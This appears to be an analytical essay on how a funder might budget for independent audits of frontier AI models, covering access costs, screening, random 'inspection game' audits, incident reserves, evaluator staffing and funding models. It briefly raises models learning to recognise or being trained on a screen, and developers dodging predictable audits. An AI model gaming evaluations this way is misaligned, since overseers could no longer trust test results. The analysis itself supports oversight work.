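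The developer has some control over the fixed cost, which it could use to avoid scrutiny. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), a mathematical study of how to pay and inspect many agents, finds that an inspector with a limited budget may ignore a large share of those who are expensive to inspect. Agents might therefore escape inspection by raising the cost of inspecting them. In the invented example, a developer would only have to raise the cost of access from 60 to 73, perhaps through a few months of contract negotiations, for a funder with 100 units to go back to the API.

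A funder can respond by treating unexplained obstacles as evidence against the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Making the developer pay the fixed cost would be more effective. A funder with 70 units could then spend 35 on each question and expect to find 1.65 problems, and the developer would have a reason to keep the cost down.

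### Real prices

Evaluators rarely publish what an evaluation costs. Brundage and colleagues give the best available estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. They divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how confident readers can be in the result. These levels are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3.

At AAL-1, a small team takes most of what the company says at face value. At AAL-2, auditors gather their own evidence over several months and can detect problems such as cherry-picked test results. At AAL-3, auditors monitor the whole company continuously for several years. An AAL-4 audit would have to withstand a well-funded attempt to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

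| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research credit | $1,000 |
| AAL-1 audit | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 audit | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit | Several million dollars a year |
| Contributions to METR in 2024 | $13.6 million |
| Project Canary, for RAND and METR | About $38 million |
| Commitments to METR in six months of 2026 | About $71 million |
| UK AISI's annual funding | £66 million |

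CNBC (2026) reported the figure for METR's 2024 contributions, and METR itself announced the $71 million in August. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years. RAND (2024), a research organisation, announced the Project Canary grant for developing tests of dangerous capabilities and running them on each new generation of models before release. The money came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors.

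At these prices, $71 million would pay for 71,000 research credits or at most 71 audits at AAL-2. METR would have trouble spending it on either. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. The six at Anthropic are more than 12% of them, and placing six at each of five developers would take up most of the staff.

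Other evaluators have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the non-profits and government institutes specialising in frontier safety employed only a few hundred people full-time. They put Apollo Research's staff at 15–20, so the six people it agreed to send to OpenAI could be more than a third of the total.

A funder therefore has two budgets, one of money and one of skilled people. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a model by Hohzaki that treats deciding which inspectors to send where and dividing the money as separate problems. When skilled people are scarcer than money, the funder should rank projects by what they are likely to find per week of expert time. More money then helps mainly if it is spent on training new evaluators, attracting people from other fields or automating tedious work.

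Deep access can look very good on this measure once it is in place. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March found several new weaknesses in three weeks. The rest of this section assumes that an evaluator costs $300,000 a year with overheads, which puts the staff cost of those three weeks at about $17,000. But the researcher could do this only because METR had already built up the security and the relationship with Anthropic that such work requires.

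### What developers give in kind

The funder's budget covers only part of the cost, because developers also contribute model use, processors, laptops, office space and their own staff's time. In METR's six days at OpenAI, these contributions were worth more than the evaluators' wages. METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits, while the three researchers' time would have cost about $69,000 if each worked for four weeks, including the writing.

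The list price of donated credits is higher than their cost to the developer, but it is what a funder would have to pay without the gift. A funder that counts only its own spending will tend to prefer arrangements that rely heavily on gifts, and may be unable to continue them if the developer stops giving. For each project, the funder should record both its own spending and the list price of the gifts, and it should set aside some money to replace the gifts that matter most.

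Free model use also complicates METR's independence. METR can't accept donations even from AI companies' employees or at their direction, but it uses the companies' free tokens for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could put pressure on METR by reducing its supply of free tokens. This would be harder if developers gave every qualified evaluator a standard allowance.

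Some evaluators accept other support besides tokens. According to a blog post by Stan Ventures, OpenAI's policy is to compensate evaluators with funding or subsidised computing, but never on the condition that their results are favourable.

### Screening first

Most models probably don't need a deep audit, but the funder doesn't know in advance which ones do. It can test every model cheaply and save deep audits for those with a warning sign, such as a jump in dangerous capabilities, an unusually good score on honesty tests, an incident, or a developer's refusal to share a document.

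Suppose developers release 40 models in a year and four have a serious hidden problem. A cheap test costs $50,000 per model. A deep audit costs $1 million and finds the problem, if there is one, 80% of the time. The funder has $10 million. These numbers are invented, although the price of the deep audit is at the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-2.

Without screening, the funder can audit ten models at random. On average one of them has a problem, and the funder finds 0.8 problems.

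Now suppose the funder spends $2 million on screening all 40 models. The screen flags three of the four bad models and four of the 36 sound ones. More than half of the warnings are false, but the funder can afford to audit all seven flagged models and expects to find 2.4 problems, three times as many as before. It also has $1 million left.

| Screen | Models flagged | Deep audits | Problems found |
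|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 0.8 |
| Flags 3 of 4 bad models and 4 of 36 sound ones | 7 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Flags 3 of 4 bad models and 12 of 36 sound ones | 15 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Flags 1 of 4 bad models and 4 of 36 sound ones | 5 | 8 | 1.0 |

If the screen flags more models than the funder can afford to audit, the funder audits a random selection of them. If it flags fewer, the funder spends the rest of the budget auditing randomly chosen unflagged models. Screening is still better than no screening with three times as many false alarms, but it is barely worth its cost if it misses most of the bad models. This could easily happen if models learned to recognise the screen or developers trained their models on it.

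Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division by time. Auditors would study slow-changing things such as a company's governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. A funder could use the monitoring as its screen.

An auditor who can't read every record can also screen them by checking a random sample. This is how METR's researchers discovered that they lacked most of the relevant transcripts at OpenAI. If 5% of the records in a large archive are false or missing, a random sample of 59 drawn by the auditor has a 95% chance of including at least one false or missing record.

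### Audits that developers can't predict

A developer that knows what triggers a deep audit can try to avoid the trigger. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s as "inspection games". *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) sets out the simplest version, in which one inspector faces one inspectee who may break a rule. The inspectee would break the rule if the inspector never came, but inspecting every time would waste money because the inspectee would always obey. The usual solution is for both to act at random, each with particular probabilities.

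Suppose a developer gains $g$ by skipping a safety check if nobody notices, and loses $f$ if somebody does. If an evaluator audits with probability $q$ and an audit catches the breach with probability $d$, skipping the check doesn't pay when

$$qd > \frac{g}{g+f}$$

If the loss is nine times the gain, the right-hand side is 0.1, so an evaluator whose audits catch 80% of breaches has to audit at least one release in eight. A legal fine can make $f$ large, but a private evaluator can only threaten bad publicity, so it would have to audit more often to have the same effect.

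The fixed cost of deep access is another reason to choose at random. *Inspection and crime prevention* reports a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector with two inspectees. The inspector should spread effort over both if each extra unit of effort detects less than the last, but concentrate on one chosen at random if each extra unit detects more.

A fixed cost has a similar effect, because spending the first 60 units doesn't detect anything. A funder with 70 units who gave 35 to each of two developers couldn't get deep access to either. If the funder tossed a coin and spent everything on one developer, it would have a 39% chance of finding a problem at that developer, so each developer would face about a 20% chance of being caught before the coin was tossed.

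Developers can also keep track of how many inspections remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) covers an inspector with fewer inspections than there are periods in which the inspectee could misbehave. If the inspector can commit in advance to a randomised plan, the inspectee obeys the rules until the last inspection is over, after which it no longer risks being caught. If a funder announces two deep audits a year and completes both by June, developers know they won't be audited again until January.

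It could avoid this by publishing the chance of an audit each month but not the number of audits left. A public lottery would show that nobody had picked a developer out of spite or spared one as a favour. Developers would have to agree to the lottery before the draw, since a company that can refuse after being drawn will do so when it has most to hide. Even the European Commission might have difficulty choosing purely at random, because Article 92 requires a particular reason for evaluating a model. It could perhaps draw lots among the models it already had a reason to evaluate.

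Random audits rarely find problems. In the screening example, only one of the 33 models that pass the good screen has a problem, so a $1 million audit of a randomly chosen one finds something about 2% of the time. Random audits also take years to show how many problems the screen is missing. If ten audits found nothing, the funder could conclude only that no more than about 26% of the models that pass have problems, even if the audits were perfect. The main reason to pay for them is to deter developers from designing their models or their paperwork to pass the screen.

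### A reserve for incidents

Nobody planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack before it happened. Suppose that an investigation costs $500,000 and that incidents serious enough to need one occur independently, twice a year on average. A reserve of $1 million would be enough in about 68% of years. A reserve of $2 million, which would pay for four investigations, would be enough in about 95%.

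In the screening example, setting aside $2 million means giving up the random audit and one of the seven audits of flagged models. The expected number of problems found by screening falls from 2.4 to about 2.1. But the funder will spend only about half of the reserve in an average year, and can use the rest for audits in the last months. Those audits also prevent the year-end lull that *Recursive Inspection Games* warns about. The funder's rules must let it carry money over if an incident happens in December.

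Evaluators also need to reserve part of their budget for checking fixes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Money alone wouldn't have solved this, because an evaluator also needs a working version of the model in time, and staff who are still available to test it when it arrives.

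### A few deep teams or many outside groups

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems, from a few embedded evaluators with extensive access to many outside auditors with less access but more independence.

An embedded team sees internal models and records that outsiders can't. It only has to set up access once, and it understands the company better each month. Using one team also limits how many people learn the developer's secrets. But the team depends on one company for everything it sees, and if it is too trusting or too cautious, nobody else can correct it.

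Outside groups bring more ideas. One may know a lot about biology, another about persuasion and a third about the problems users face in a particular country. Brundage and colleagues argue that a broad pool of qualified auditors encourages new methods and reduces the damage if one auditor fails. A group that uses public models also has less to lose by criticising the developer.

In an invented example, half of all serious problems are visible from outside the developer and half only from inside. An embedded team has a 70% chance of finding either kind, but there is a 20% chance that its dependence on the developer keeps a finding out of its report, so it reports 56% of problems on average. Each outside group has a 20% chance of finding a problem that is visible from outside and no chance of finding the other kind.

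| Evaluators | Share of problems found and published |
|---|---|
| Ten outside groups | 45% |
| One embedded team | 56% |
| One embedded team and five outside groups | 71% |
| One embedded team and ten outside groups | 76% |
| Two embedded teams from different organisations | 81% |

The first five outside groups add 15 percentage points to the share of problems the embedded team finds, and the next five add only 5 more. These figures assume that the groups work independently. If all ten ran the same benchmark and succeeded or failed together, they would find only 10% of problems on their own. A funder should therefore pay outside groups to try different approaches rather than repeat a popular test.

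Two embedded teams do best, but they cost the most and would need more of the people who are hardest to find. They would also have to be independent in practice, because if both wanted the same developer to invite them back, both might leave out the same finding.

As a compromise, a lead auditor with deep access could bring in specialists for particular questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest this for fields such as biological weapons, where few organisations have all the necessary skills. They would also let recent employees of AI companies work on a narrow part of an audit, though not lead it, because a strict ban would exclude many of the best-qualified people. Bringing in specialists spreads the fixed cost over more questions, but they still see only what the lead auditor's access covers.

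### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators now live mostly on donations and payments from developers. These are the main alternatives:

| Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under test | The developer | Evaluators want repeat business |
| A pool of developers | An independent fund | Developers may shape or leave the fund |
| Government | A regulator or institute | Politics and slow hiring |
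| Donors | Usually the evaluator | Income can stop suddenly |
| Insurers | The insurer | The largest risks are hard to price |

Developer fees are the fastest way to expand evaluation. Based on Tom's Guide's figures, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in AI safety, and no existing donor-funded evaluator comes close to that. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that after an unfavourable report, an auditor has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

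A contract can guarantee an evaluator's fee for this year's report, but not next year's work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. In other industries, the typical warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from a single client. Evaluators would struggle to stay below that level because there are so few frontier developers. The White House accord had six signatories, according to NPR, and an evaluator that earned all its income equally from them would get nearly 17% from each. To get below 15%, it would need other kinds of client, as accounting firms have, and those clients may bring their own conflicts of interest.

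With a pooled fund, developers still pay for assessments but don't choose the assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimates this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. If five companies contributed $20 million each, the fund would receive $100 million a year.

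Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founders and provide the fund's initial money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's choice of assessor can stop paying. A legally required levy would prevent that. Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of risk, because a developer that rents its computers could pay very little into the fund even if its model is dangerous.

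Public money avoids dependence on developers. Some already goes to private evaluators. UK AISI supports METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own interests in AI companies, and the US request to withhold models from UK AISI shows that a public evaluator can lose access for political reasons. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small for a system that has to grow. The latest philanthropic commitments to METR are large enough to weaken the objection about size in its case, but not for the smaller groups.

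Insurers would have a strong interest in accurate audits, since they would pay for harm caused by problems the auditors missed. Brundage and colleagues think this model deserves particular attention. It might suit ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. It suits catastrophes less well, because one catastrophe could produce more claims than any insurer could pay. Koivula and Tlaie think the model would also need laws that make clear who is liable.

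Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any single funding model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. But they wanted progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Anthropic agrees with the direction, and said in a blog post quoted by CNBC that funding should in the long term come from pooled or government sources.

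Lawmakers have concentrated on who may evaluate models. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license private "independent verification organisations". The idea came from the policy non-profit Fathom, whose chief executive fears that unsupervised evaluators would start approving everything to keep their clients. OpenAI supports the licensing provision. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. Licensing can exclude incompetent firms, but if developers can choose their evaluator, they can still pick the most lenient licensed firm.

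It may be best for developers to pay for access and for a fund to pay the evaluators. Developers know how to make access cheap and would save money by doing so. The fund would also choose the evaluators, so they wouldn't lose their income for writing an unfavorable report.

### Dividing $20 million

This is how a funder with $20 million a year might divide its budget, using the invented numbers from the screening example. The example assumes that developers provide model use, computing and access for free.

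| Use | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | $2 million | Cheap tests of all 40 models |
| Audits after a warning | $7 million | Seven deep audits |
| Random audits | $5 million | Five deep audits of models that passed the screen |
| Embedded team | $2 million | Six people at one developer for a year |
| Outside groups | $2 million | Twenty grants of $100,000 |
| Reserve | $2 million | Up to four investigations |

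With five random audits, each of the 33 models that passed the screen has a 15% chance of a deep audit. If a model has a problem, the overall chance of finding it is 12%, which is just enough to deter a developer whose loss if caught would be nine times its gain. The grants are a hundred times the size of a research credit, so they can pay for someone's time as well as model access.

Staff would be harder to find than money. If two-thirds of the cost of each deep audit is staff, the twelve audits need about 27 full-time people and the embedded team needs another six. Together, they would make up most of an organisation the size of METR. A funder that could hire only half that many people should probably cut the random audits first if it cannot punish what they find.

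If each of the twelve deep audits used as many tokens as METR did in its six days at OpenAI, their model use would cost $4.8 million at list price. If developers stopped donating that use, the funder would have to cancel about four audits to pay for model use in the other eight.

These proportions wouldn't suit a funder with $2 million. It would have $700,000 for audits after a warning and $500,000 for random audits, and neither amount would pay for a single deep audit. The funder would do better to spend the money on screening and outside groups, or to put it into a larger fund.
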